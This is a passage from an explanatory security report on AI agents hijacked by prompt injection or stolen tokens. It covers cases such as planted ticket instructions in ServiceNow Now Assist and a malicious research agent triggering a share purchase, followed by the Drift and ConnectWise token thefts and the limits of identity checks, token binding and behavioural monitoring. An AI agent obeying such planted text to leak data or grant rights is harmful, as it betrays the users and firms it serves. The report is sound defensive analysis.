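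An agent can also use tools it lacks by asking another agent for help. The security company AppOmni demonstrated this in Now Assist, an AI product from the business software company ServiceNow. A user with few rights wrote a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, it recruited a more capable agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. Both agents were working with the administrator's rights, and neither had to send an email because the user could read the copied contents in their own ticket. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents' behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but it describes the settings specifically enough for ServiceNow's customers to check.

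Limiting the rights that an agent passes to another agent doesn't stop the second agent from influencing the first. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a financial assistant that asked an outside research agent for market news. The research agent was malicious and sent extra instructions during the exchange, which led the financial assistant to buy ten shares without its user's knowledge. Kolhe describes the research agent as having inherited the tool for buying shares. But in Unit 42's account, the financial assistant used its own tool, so the attack would have worked even if the research agent had received no rights. Unit 42 had not seen this attack outside its laboratory and considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

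Data can also travel beyond the systems that the permissions cover. In an example from O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?*, an agent with access to quarterly revenue passes the figures to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside drawing service. The figures leave the company even though each agent stays within its task as it interprets it.

### Does a compromised agent make the kill chain obsolete?

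Security teams often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a term from military targeting. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven phases. The attacker researches a target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, triggers it, installs lasting access, opens a channel for remote commands and finally steals or damages something. The attacker must complete every phase, so blocking any one of them stops the attack.

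An article in The Hacker News (2026) argues that AI agents overturn this model. A commercial partner contributed the article, which advertises the security vendor Reco. It lists six stages of a typical intrusion (different from Lockheed Martin's seven) and claims that a compromised agent "skips all of them by default" because the agent already has broad permissions, connections to many systems and a legitimate reason to move data.

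| Stage in the article | With a stolen token | With a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Remains: the attacker must get the token | Remains: the text must reach the agent, and the model must follow it |
| Persistence (keeping access) | Saved until the token expires or someone cancels it | Remains if the attack has to last beyond one session |
| Reconnaissance (finding the data) | Mostly remains | Partly saved: the agent can search for the attacker |
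| Lateral movement (entering further systems) | Saved for systems the token opens | Saved for systems the agent can use |
| Privilege escalation (gaining more rights) | Saved if the token's rights are enough | Saved if the agent's rights are enough |
| Exfiltration (getting the data out) | Remains, but is easy: answers go to the attacker | Remains: the agent needs a way to send data out |

The claim is strongest for lateral movement and privilege escalation. An intruder on an ordinary employee's laptop might need weeks to reach the customer database and then the file store. An intruder who compromises an agent that works with both already has access to them.

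The article's account has no initial access step only because it starts with an agent that is already compromised. Its main example is OpenClaw, an agent with a public marketplace where, according to the article, about 12% of the add-ons were malicious. Publishing a malicious add-on and waiting for someone to install it is a form of initial access, and defenders have a chance to block the attack at that stage.

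The article also says that the agent's activity history gives the attacker a perfect map of the data. A stolen token may not come with that history, and Cloudflare's records of the 2025 Drift thefts show that the attacker spent days exploring before the main theft. A hijacked agent can do more of this exploration for the attacker, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on attacks that use prompt injection. It examines 36 incidents and studies and maps each onto seven stages that it defines. Every case needed a way in and ended with a harmful action. About half included persistence, and just under a third spread to other agents, users or applications. Only two used a channel for remote commands, and only one explored the application from inside. Attackers could usually skip that exploration because they had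 written their instructions for a particular product in advance.

At least 21 of the 36 attacks went through four or more stages, according to the abstract of the paper by Brodt and colleagues. The introduction gives 15, but the list of cases supports the higher number. That number is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents let attackers skip every stage. However, most of the cases were researchers' demonstrations, and a researcher may add a stage to show that it is possible. The paper also uses "privilege escalation" to mean getting a model past its refusals, which someone with a stolen token doesn't need to do.

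Every version of the attack still includes the final phase of the 2011 model. Hutchins and colleagues included data collection and extraction in that phase and listed the audit log as the way to detect it. An attacker with an agent's permissions still has to read the data, and each read can leave a log entry. The article argues that this activity looks normal, but it also advertises a product that distinguishes normal automation from suspicious deviations. Such a product could work only if some attacks look different from normal activity.

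The number of stages an attacker can skip depends on what the agent can access. If the agent can read all 2,000 folders and send mail, an attacker who compromises it may only need to choose a folder and an address. If it can read only a single folder of product brochures and can't send anything, the attacker would still have to find another system, gain rights to it and get the data out, much as Lockheed Martin's analysts described in 2011.

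## Why do checks on identity pass a compromised agent?

Organisations that want to catch intruders usually start with their logins. Identity-based detection checks who is making a call, with what credential and from where, and whether the caller's permissions cover it. These checks are suited to catching an outsider who has guessed a password and logs in from another continent, but an attacker who acts through Ana's sales assistant can often pass all of them.

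### What the checks look for

Entra ID Protection, a Microsoft service that looks for suspicious logins to corporate accounts, shows what such checks can use. According to Microsoft, its "impossible travel" alert appears when one account is active in two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. Another alert compares a login's network address, location, device and browser with the user's past logins. For a new user, this alert stays off for at least five days while the service establishes what is normal for them. Other alerts cover anonymous networks such as Tor, passwords that turn up in leaked collections, and users who refuse a login prompt they didn't trigger.

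MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2017), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, recommends looking for much the same signs of an intruder in someone else's account. These include logins at odd hours or from odd places, impossible travel between logins, and repeated failures at the second authentication factor.

Each signal depends on an assumption about the attacker, and several also assume that a person is logging in:

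| Signal | Assumption about the attacker | Use for an agent that logs in without a person |
|---|---|---|
| New account | Needs an account of their own | Works, but an attacker with the agent's rights may never create one |
| Failed logins | Has to guess a password | Little, since agents mostly use keys and tokens too long to guess |
| Unfamiliar device or location | Works from somewhere else | Partial: no personal device, but the network address still helps |
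| Impossible travel | Is active at the same time as the real user, far away | Little, since one program can run in two data centres at once |
| Missing or refused second factor | Has the password but not the phone | None |
| New grant of privilege | Finds the account's existing rights too small | Works, if the attacker needs more rights |
| Refused requests | Doesn't know the limits of the account | Works, though an agent may also cause refusals by mistake |

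Some of these assumptions are unreliable even for people. The attackers in the Instagram takeovers connected through IP addresses near their victims' homes, which is an easy way to get past a location check.

Fewer identity checks are available for software than for people. Microsoft says that programs' accounts can't perform multifactor authentication and that programs have to store their credentials somewhere. Its service spends between 2 and 60 days learning how a program normally signs in, then looks for a new network address, country, type of credential, client software or target system. An authorised change to the program's configuration can also set off the alert, so administrators can expect some false alarms when they move an agent to a new server.

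According to Microsoft's guidance, agents usually lack the second factor, managed device and location that access rules for people depend on. None of the six risk detections that Microsoft lists for agents mentions location or device. Microsoft also warns that a firm with no access policy for its agents allows all their token requests by default. Unless the firm has a rule that blocks risky agents, Microsoft's service can rate an agent as high-risk and still issue tokens to it.

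Delegated access involves a person, but only briefly, when they approve it. Ana used her passkey this morning, on her own laptop, in her usual office. This is good evidence that she approved the sales assistant's access, but it doesn't show what the assistant is doing with her token at 14:02.

### Three lines of argument

The case that identity checks must fail against a compromised agent is short:

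1. Identity checks test four things: the caller, the credential, the context (such as the network address, device and time) and the entitlement, meaning whether the caller's permissions cover the call.
2. A compromised agent presents the same four as it did before the attack.
3. Therefore, checks that passed the agent before the attack will pass it afterwards.

If a check is a function of only the caller, credential, context and entitlement, it returns the same result whenever those four inputs are the same, no matter who is behind the request.

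Premise 1 is close to a definition, and real products don't always fit it. Entra ID Protection is an identity product, but it also has a behaviour-based alert for users who open an uncommon number of possibly sensitive files. Its check on a program's target system is a borderline case. So the argument applies to one type of check, and an identity product may include others.

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and it is true of some routes and false of others:

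| Route | Caller | Credential | Context | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or planted memory | Same | Same | Same | Same, within the agent's rights |
| Control of the agent's machine | Same | Same, perhaps with others | Mostly the same | Same, within the agent's rights |
| Malicious tool that steers the agent | Same | Same | Same | Same, within the agent's rights |
| Stolen-token use, including by a tool's operator | Same | A working copy | Different | Same, within the token's rights |

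A hijacked agent can pass identity checks because its requests carry real credentials. When the planted email led Ana's assistant to search for other customers' discounts, the request came from the assistant's usual server with Ana's genuine token, and Ana is allowed to read discounts. An attacker could still get caught by requesting data Ana isn't allowed to read. If the email had asked for salaries, for example, the database would have refused the request and recorded the refusal.

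The entitlement column also depends on how specific the firm's permissions are. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that the details of an agent's call, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment, are usually what matter most. A rule that lets an agent use the payments system, with no further limits, allows any payment. If Ana's token had covered only contracts in Lyon, the search for discounts would have failed an ordinary entitlement check. Premise 2 therefore holds partly because permissions are broad, and a firm can make it less true by narrowing them.

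An attacker who controls the agent's machine can mostly pass checks on identity, because the attacker's code calls from the right address with the right credential. On cloud servers, the attacker may not need to find a stored secret. Microsoft's cloud can attach a "managed identity" to a server, which lets programs there request access tokens, and the MITRE ATT&CK entry on cloud accounts describes attackers who take over such a server and obtain its tokens. Microsoft's risk detection for software accounts doesn't currently cover managed identities. The attacker's code may still stand out if it uses different client software from the agent's or contacts systems the agent never used. Security software on the machine may also notice the malware, a chance of detection that doesn't exist with prompt injection.

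A thief who uses a stolen token connects from a different machine, which breaks the premise on context. Programs tend to connect from a small set of addresses, so the change should be easier to spot for an agent than for an employee who travels. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits several controls, including network address restrictions, with stopping thieves who tried to use Okta's stolen Drift tokens.

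But checking the address helps only if it happens when the token is used. A thief can use a copied access token on the customer database without contacting the authorisation server, which handles logins. If the database verifies only the token, nothing checks the thief's address and there is no unusual login to detect. The thief does have to contact the authorisation server to use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that an application exchanges for new access tokens. Microsoft's "anomalous token" alert covers refresh tokens and the tokens that keep users logged in, but Microsoft warns that at low and medium risk levels the alert is more likely than normal to be false.

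### Binding a token to its rightful client

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. A firm can instead use tokens that work only together with a secret key that never leaves the client. The server can then refuse a request from an attacker who has stolen only the token, rather than relying on somebody to notice that the request came from a different context.

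Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one such method. It uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The agent signs messages with the private key, and anyone can verify the signatures with the public key. For Ana's assistant, it would work like this:

1. The assistant asks the authorisation server for a token. It attaches a proof, which is a short document that contains its public key and that it has signed with its private key.
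2. The server issues an access token that works only with this public key.
3. For every request to the customer database, the assistant signs a new proof. The proof covers the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token (a short code calculated from it).
4. The database verifies the signature and compares the key in the proof with the key for which the server issued the token. It also checks the other details, and it refuses the request if anything fails to match.

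A thief who has copied only the token can't complete step 3. Copying a proof too helps very little, because each proof works for only one address and one type of request, and the database should accept it for only seconds or minutes. A database that stores the proofs' unique numbers can reject a proof even if it is reused immediately.

Mutual TLS gets a similar result from the encrypted connection itself. On an ordinary secure website, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too and proves that it has the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, describe how the authorisation server can put a hash of this certificate in the access token. The database accepts the token only if

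hash(certificate on this connection) = hash in the token

and otherwise returns an error. DPoP suits applications for which client certificates are awkward, such as those that run in a browser.

Both methods protect against a copied token only if the attacker hasn't also copied the private key. They therefore add little protection when an agent stores the token and the key in the same configuration file. Keeping the key inside a security chip is safer, because software can use the chip to sign data but can't extract the key.

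Even then, an attacker who can run code on the agent's machine can request signatures. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can produce valid proofs for as long as the client is online, and can use them from another device. The attacker may also create proofs with future dates for later use. A server can block these future-dated proofs by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose.

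Binding does nothing against a hijacked agent, because the hijacked agent is still the rightful client. When the model returns the tool call for other customers' discounts, the agent program signs a proof for it exactly as it did for the contract search, and the database verifies that the signature is genuine. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of a request, which may contain the details of a search. Extending the proof to the body wouldn't help here, because it would correctly show that the assistant sent the search but not whether Ana wanted it.

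### Two histories, one log

Suppose an investigator later finds this line in the database's log: "14:02, sales-assistant for ana, read discounts, allowed". Ana may have asked for the discounts to prepare for a negotiation, or the agent may have been following instructions in the planted email. The database would receive the same request and write the same line in either case, so the investigator can't tell from the line which happened.

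*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves a related result about a simpler question: which actions belong to which delegation, meaning a lasting grant of authority from a user to an agent. Standard logs record who acted, what they did, to which resource and with what outcome, and tracing systems also record which request caused which. If none of these fields depends on the delegation, two histories that differ only in which delegation an action belongs to produce identical records, and no analysis can tell them apart from the records alone.

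The paper's first example doesn't show this, because its two supposedly different groupings put the same three actions together. The proof doesn't need that example, and a later example does show it. In that one, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report. These five actions look like one task when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool, and five when grouped by trace identifier.

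Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk and its owner Cisco, also simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. In two of three types of workflow, one conventional way of grouping events typically recovered 4% to 6% of a delegation's actions. Two broader methods typically recovered all of them, but included so many other events that their ambiguity scores ranged from 130 to more than 100,000, where 1 is perfect. The researchers chose many overlapping tasks and retries to strain these methods, so a small firm with one agent would probably have much less trouble.

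Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between agents and tools that attaches a delegation's identifier to every call. The investigator could then list everything the assistant did under Ana's grant. That list would include the search for discounts under Ana's name, with nothing to mark it as the attacker's. Mishra and Sharad state that deciding whether injected text caused an action is outside the scope of their system.

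With a shared account, the investigator has no starting point. If the log contains only "crm-service" and 40 employees were using the agent at 14:02, any of their sessions could have led to the search. If the agent impersonates Ana instead, the investigator may wrongly suspect her.

### What two names in a token add

In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for swapping one token for another, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define a token field called "act" that names the acting party alongside the user. The field can also describe a chain of several agents. With both names in the log, the investigator can go directly to Ana's sessions with the assistant. The firm can suspend the assistant while Ana keeps working. It can also set rules for the combination of user and agent, so that Ana may open salary records herself but not through an agent. South recommends reading and logging both names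 at a gateway in front of the firm's systems.

A rule of that kind can stop a hijacked agent because it narrows what the agent is entitled to do. The request for discounts carries "sales-assistant for ana" whether it came from Ana's question or from the customer's email, so checking the names alone can't stop it.

Naming both parties is also harder in practice than in the standard. The authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft by an independent author, notes that existing specifications provide the field but no consistent way to describe who is acting for whom across organisations. Another proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, has expired without becoming a standard. It would have identified the particular agent when the user gives consent and authenticated it when the server issues the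 token.

Longer chains of delegation lose more information about where a task began. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent gives a task to a second, which uses an add-on from another company to call an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "attribution gap" for calls like this, where every participant has a valid identity but nobody can trace the action to a task a person authorised.

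The best evidence for separating Ana's request from the attacker's would be the agent's record of its context, if the firm keeps one. It would contain Ana's question, the planted email and the tool call that followed. An investigator who reads them in order could probably work out what happened, although a model's output doesn't show which sentence caused it. But *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* objects that conventional logs come from the same party whose conduct they are supposed to document. An attacker who controls the agent's machine may be able to alter the agent's records, but would need further access to alter the database's.

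### Insiders, dupes and valid accounts

Security teams faced this problem long before they had agents. A bank clerk who sells customers' details is a real employee, using their own password at their usual desk, and may need to open those records for work. All four identity checks pass. Token binding has to account for such employees too. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who prepares DPoP proofs on an office computer and copies them to another machine for use outside the bank's audit controls. The server-chosen value described above would stop this attack, but the employee could still misuse the office computer itself.

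A hijacked agent is more like an honest clerk who pays a forged invoice than a dishonest clerk. The honest clerk is authorized to make payments and believes that this one is part of the job. A dishonest clerk has a motive and may plan for months, whereas an agent can serve an attacker in one tool call and Ana in the next, and it may return to normal as soon as the planted email drops out of its context.

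Agents also differ from human clerks in scale and in the evidence they leave. One email can mislead every agent session that retrieves it, whereas a fraudster usually has to persuade clerks one at a time. But a firm can keep a complete copy of what its agent read before acting, which it can't do for a clerk. It can also rerun the agent on the same material, although the result may differ.

Stolen-token use has a more exact precedent in MITRE ATT&CK's "valid accounts" technique, defined as obtaining and abusing the credentials of existing accounts. MITRE notes that attackers with such access may avoid malware to make themselves harder to detect. The definition fits prompt injection poorly because that attacker never obtains a credential. Most of the detection advice also fits poorly, because it focuses on strange logins and a hijacked agent doesn't need to make one. The advice is more useful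 against stolen tokens, since it includes watching for software accounts that people suddenly use interactively and for container credentials (those of programs in isolated packages) that appear on unexpected machines.

The entry also explains that attackers like the accounts of former employees because the original user is no longer there to notice anything strange. An agent's own account has a similar weakness even while it is in daily use. Ana might question a login prompt she didn't expect or a sent message she didn't write. Nobody knows the account of an agent that works overnight that well unless the firm assigns someone to watch it.

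Attackers who use valid accounts can still be detected. The ATT&CK entry names dozens of groups and campaigns that used them, including the Carbanak gang, which used bank employees' credentials to send itself millions of dollars. The entry covers only attacks that investigators eventually discovered, so we can't tell from it how many others went unnoticed.

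## What happened when attackers used stolen application tokens?

In August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software firm Salesloft, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. Companies put Drift on their websites so that visitors could contact them. Many had also connected it to Salesforce, a cloud service that stores customer records, and each connection relied on an OAuth token. The thieves stole those tokens and used them to send requests to Salesforce from their own machines.

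Salesloft, Google and Cloudflare all say that attackers stole tokens, and none mentions planted text or a manipulated model. Tokens with the same permissions from an application without AI would have given the attackers the same access.

### How the thieves got the tokens

The attack began at Salesloft months before any customer lost data. An intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder downloaded source code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows, and explored the Salesloft and Drift applications. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

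CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were in that cloud environment. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That may be true of the chat software, but customers still had no way to see or protect the place where Salesloft kept their tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google advisory, dates the use of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported large volumes of Salesforce data, then searched it for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google believes this search was the main purpose of the thefts. If a customer had pasted a password into a support ticket, the thieves could use it to reach a system that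 Drift had never been connected to.

Besides the Salesforce data, the stolen tokens exposed some email. Google found that on 9 August someone had used tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, so the thieves could not use them to read other accounts at the same company.

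Estimates of the number of victims vary because they count different things. Okta says the attack compromised applications at more than 700 organisations, but it also uses that number for the organisations whose tokens the thieves held. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. The safest reading is that the thieves could have entered more than 700 organisations and did enter a large but unpublished share of them.

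### Eleven days at Cloudflare

The most detailed public record comes from Cloudflare (2025), a company that runs network and security services for websites. It used Drift on its own site and kept its customer support cases in Salesforce. Its investigators later reconstructed the theft almost to the second. All times are in UTC:

| Date | Time | Event | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 22:14 | The thieves log in with the stolen credential and list every type of record | Unfamiliar address at AWS |
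| 13 August | 19:33 | They log in again, look up the structure of support cases and run a broad query on them | Same address, large response |
| 14 August | 00:17 to 11:09 | They count accounts, contacts and users, study how staff handle cases, and look up the limits on automated requests | Questions about the whole database |
| 16 August | 19:26 | They return after two days and count the cases | Same address |
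| 17 August | 11:11 | They log in, count the cases again and start a bulk export, which runs for 3 minutes and 22 seconds | Second unfamiliar address, at DigitalOcean; bulk export |
| 17 August | 11:15 | They delete the export job, 24 seconds after it finishes | Deleted job |
| 20 August | | Salesloft cancels Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers | |
| 23 August | | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | |

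The export contained the text of support cases but no attachments. Cloudflare searched its copy of the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced. It found no suspicious use of them.

The short export was the main theft but probably not the first. Cloudflare says the query on 13 August had already taken customer data and returned one of the larger responses. Cloudflare also thinks the thieves looked up the request limits to avoid detection, and they plainly deleted the job to hide the export.

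The IP address used for the first login was already in Cloudflare's records. On 9 August, someone at that address had used TruffleHog, a program that searches for leaked secrets, to test whether a Cloudflare customer's API token still worked. The token didn't work. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from but suggests an earlier Drift victim may have been the source. One failed test of a customer's token would have given Cloudflare little reason to suspect a threat to its Salesforce account.

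### What monitoring could have noticed

The earliest sign of the attack was the IP address the thieves logged in from. Drift had published the range of IP addresses it used, according to Okta, so a customer could have checked each login against it. Checking only the hosting company would have been much less useful, because Drift and the thieves both used AWS.

The client software was another sign. A program that calls Salesforce normally sends a short text naming itself, called a user agent. Cloudflare lists several that it connects with the attackers, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" and the names of two general-purpose Python libraries. These probably differ from the name Drift normally sent, but Cloudflare hasn't published that name. User agents are also easy to fake, because the caller writes the text. Another on the list, "Salesforce-CLI/1.0", looks like the name of Salesforce's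 own command-line tool.

A chat window for website visitors probably doesn't need to copy the text of every support case, but Cloudflare gives no record of Drift's usual activity to compare with the export. A rule against bulk exports would suit a chat agent but not a backup service, which has to copy everything.

These signs would have left very different amounts of time to respond. An alert at the first login would have come about 21 hours before the broad query and almost 109 hours before the main export. An alert at the start of the export would have left 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Few security teams could investigate and cancel a token that quickly, so without an automatic response, the second alert would have helped mostly with the clean-up.

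Cloudflare doesn't mention any alert of its own before the vendors notified it on 23 August. When Salesloft cancelled the connections three days earlier, Cloudflare had "no indication" that this might concern it. It doesn't say whether it had rules at the time to flag unfamiliar addresses or large exports. Such rules may not have existed, may have failed to trigger, or may have produced an alert that nobody followed up. Cloudflare now advises other companies to watch for both signs, and adds that logs of traffic between two outside suppliers can be difficult to capture. This advice is some evidence, but not proof, that its own monitoring had a gap.

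The theft at Cloudflare is therefore poor evidence that behaviour-based detection fails against stolen tokens, because nobody has shown that such detection was running. It is better evidence that a capable security company can fail to notice a theft for eleven days. The vendors told Cloudflare about unusual activity connected with Drift, but neither Cloudflare nor Google explains what first alerted the vendors.

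### Okta's list of permitted addresses

Okta also used Drift with Salesforce, and the thieves had a token for its account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that their attempts to use the token failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept calls only from listed addresses, and these came from an unlisted one. Okta calls this restriction the single most important control that prevented a breach.

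Cloudflare is a useful comparison because the attackers, the application, the kind of token and the target system were the same, and the attempts against Okta matched the indicators that Google had published. Salesforce stopped the theft at Okta by checking the attackers' IP address before responding to their requests, whereas at Cloudflare investigators found the address only afterwards.

This worked without Okta's staff having to spot the attack. They found the failed attempts only when they searched their logs after hearing about the compromise at Salesloft. Refused calls are a strong warning sign, but these too went unnoticed until then.

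Address lists have limits, some of which Okta acknowledges. Many cloud services don't let customers restrict access by address. To restrict its employees' access this way too, Okta had to route all of them through a company network with fixed addresses. Restricting a supplier's software is easier, as long as the supplier publishes its addresses and keeps them stable.

The thieves might also have got around the list of permitted addresses, because Salesloft says they had been inside Drift's AWS environment. If Drift's permitted addresses belonged to that environment, and the thieves could still run programs there, they could have connected to Okta's Salesforce account from a permitted address. Nobody has reported that they tried. Token binding, which Okta also recommends, would have a similar weakness against an intruder who controls the supplier's servers.

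### Did the thieves leave no trace?

The Drift thefts don't fit well with the claim in The Hacker News article on the kill chain that such activity looks normal. The thieves logged in from unfamiliar IP addresses, and 18 of the 20 that Larsen and colleagues list were exit points for the anonymity network Tor. The thieves checked how many records of each kind Salesforce held, exported them in bulk and then deleted the export job.

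Deleting the job didn't erase these traces. Cloudflare says the deletion concealed the primary evidence, but its investigators reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs. Google also found that the deletions hadn't affected the logs. On this evidence, the use of stolen tokens was visible, but Cloudflare, and presumably many other victims, didn't notice it until the vendors contacted them.

But a company has to be able to read the traces. Google told victims to search Salesforce's event logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection, and to open a support case with Salesforce to obtain the specific queries the thieves ran, so some customers could not get the full record without help. The published evidence is also biased, because the companies that publish a timeline are the ones that had enough logs to write it. A victim with poor logs may have found much less, which would make the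 thefts there seem harder to explain than they were.

### Gainsight and ConnectWise

The method worked again within months. From late October 2025, attackers compromised Gainsight, which supplies customer-management software, and used tokens stolen from it to enter Salesforce accounts. Okta says the number of affected organisations is undisclosed, but it also mentions attackers holding tokens for more than 200 organisations, apparently in this case. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and reports that the same controls protected it. Gainsight had also published its address ranges before the attack, so other customers could have set up the same restriction.

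A year later, attackers obtained a credential for ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that copies companies' Microsoft 365 data. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) relays the findings of the security company Huntress. The service has to read mailboxes, files, chats and directory data to copy them, and write data to restore it. An attacker with its credential gets the same rights in every customer's tenant, which is that customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud.

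The backup service usually connected from private addresses inside Microsoft's Azure cloud. On the morning of 15 October 2026, token requests under its identity came from an address at an ordinary hosting company and moved from one tenant to the next within seconds. Huntress concluded that a script was working through a list.

Huntress had confirmed unauthorised logins in 162 tenants by the following evening, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In* (2026) later gave the number as 173. A much larger figure of more than 2,250 also circulated, but it counts all the tenants the attackers tried to log in to, and most of those attempts failed (Rojas, 2026, *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants*).

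A single customer would have seen only one odd login by a familiar backup service. Huntress could see the same address appear in many tenants, which made the pattern much more obvious. Cloud service providers have a similar advantage over their customers, which may partly explain why Cloudflare learned of its own breach from Salesforce and Salesloft.

### Secrets left on GitHub

Attackers can sometimes get a credential without breaking into a supplier, because developers accidentally publish one along with the source code that uses it. Microsoft's November report *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets. A thief with an application's secret can keep requesting tokens in its name until somebody replaces the secret.

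The AI agents in this campaign belonged to the attackers, who used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language models plan and carry out tests of a network's defences or real attacks on it. The stolen secrets belonged to OAuth applications, which may or may not have used AI.

From 28 October, a single address used valid application credentials to log in to several organisations' tenants, according to *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026), a news report on Microsoft's findings. In one case, the attackers took credentials and data from file storage and from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys. They also used the victim's Azure AI services.

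The speed of the attack was new. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that one agent began taking data from a Key Vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, but it succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later. GitGuardian, which sells protection against leaked secrets, sponsored the article, but the timings come from Microsoft's report.

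This attack left traces too, including the failed requests, but an alert is useful only if someone can act on it before the data is stolen. At Cloudflare, more than four days passed between the thieves' first login and the main export, whereas this victim had at most a few minutes to respond. Such a short window is a reason to prefer controls that refuse the call, such as Okta's address list, over alerts that a person has to read. However, this is only one case, and Microsoft or GitGuardian may well have publicised it because it was so fast.

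### Who was behind the thefts?

The victims' logs show what the attackers did with the credentials, but they are much weaker evidence of who the attackers were. Google calls the Drift thieves UNC6395 and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1. These are working labels for observed activity, and neither company's report identifies a person or a country. The two reports have two cloud addresses and four user agents in common, so they almost certainly describe the same thieves. Okta mentions that attackers have claimed credit for the Drift and Gainsight thefts, but that doesn't prove that one group did both.

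Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise confirmed the unauthorised access but did not at first say who was responsible. The accounts from ConnectWise and Huntress are good evidence that the credential was misused, even if Microsoft is wrong about the group.

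The GitHub campaign is even harder to attribute, and Microsoft's summary names only "threat actors". Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework, including Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon. Anyone can download ARTEX, so finding it in an attack does little to identify the attacker. A shared address is somewhat better evidence. Jones reports that the same address appeared in investigations by Microsoft and the security company Todyl, which suggests that both companies were watching the same operation but doesn't show who was running it.

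## How does monitoring detect changed behaviour under an unchanged identity?

The request logged as "14:02, sales-assistant for ana, read discounts, allowed" passes every identity check. It still looks odd if the sales assistant has written hundreds of reminders and never looked up a discount for one. Behaviour-based detection looks for such oddities by comparing what a known identity does with what it normally does, or with what someone asked it to do. Comparing it with normal activity requires a baseline, which is a statistical or rule-based description of that activity.

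### An idea from 1987

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, set out the approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally. A program that reads the audit log could therefore detect an intrusion even if nobody knew about the weakness.

Denning's model takes in records of who did what to which object and when, and uses them to build profiles of behaviour, such as how often a person logs in or how much processor time a program uses. When new activity departs too far from a profile, the system records an anomaly, and a set of rules determines what happens next. Denning had in mind both outsiders with stolen passwords and Trojan horses, malicious programs that run under the names of legitimate ones. A hijacked agent is a similar problem because its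 conduct changes while its name in the log stays the same.

Security companies now sell this as "user and entity behaviour analytics", where an entity can be a device or a software account. Newer research also defines identities more narrowly. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for ordinary computer processes and files, not for AI agents. The researchers object that some earlier detectors put all processes in one category, although a program that prints files and a web server have almost nothing in common. Their detector learns a profile for each program name, file path and network port, and raises an alert when something behaves like things with a different name. Applied to agents, this method might flag a sales assistant that starts to behave like a backup service, and the resemblance would give an investigator somewhere to start.

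### Novelty: a resource the agent has never used

The simplest test is whether the identity has done this before:

1. During a learning period, the detector lists every resource that the sales assistant uses.
2. Afterwards, it checks each new access against the list.
3. If the resource isn't on the list, it raises an alert.

Whether the search for discounts triggers an alert depends on what counts as a resource. If the list contains whole systems, the customer database is on it and the search passes. If it contains the tables inside the database, the search triggers an alert. A finer list also produces more false alarms, because the assistant will sometimes have a good reason to open a new table.

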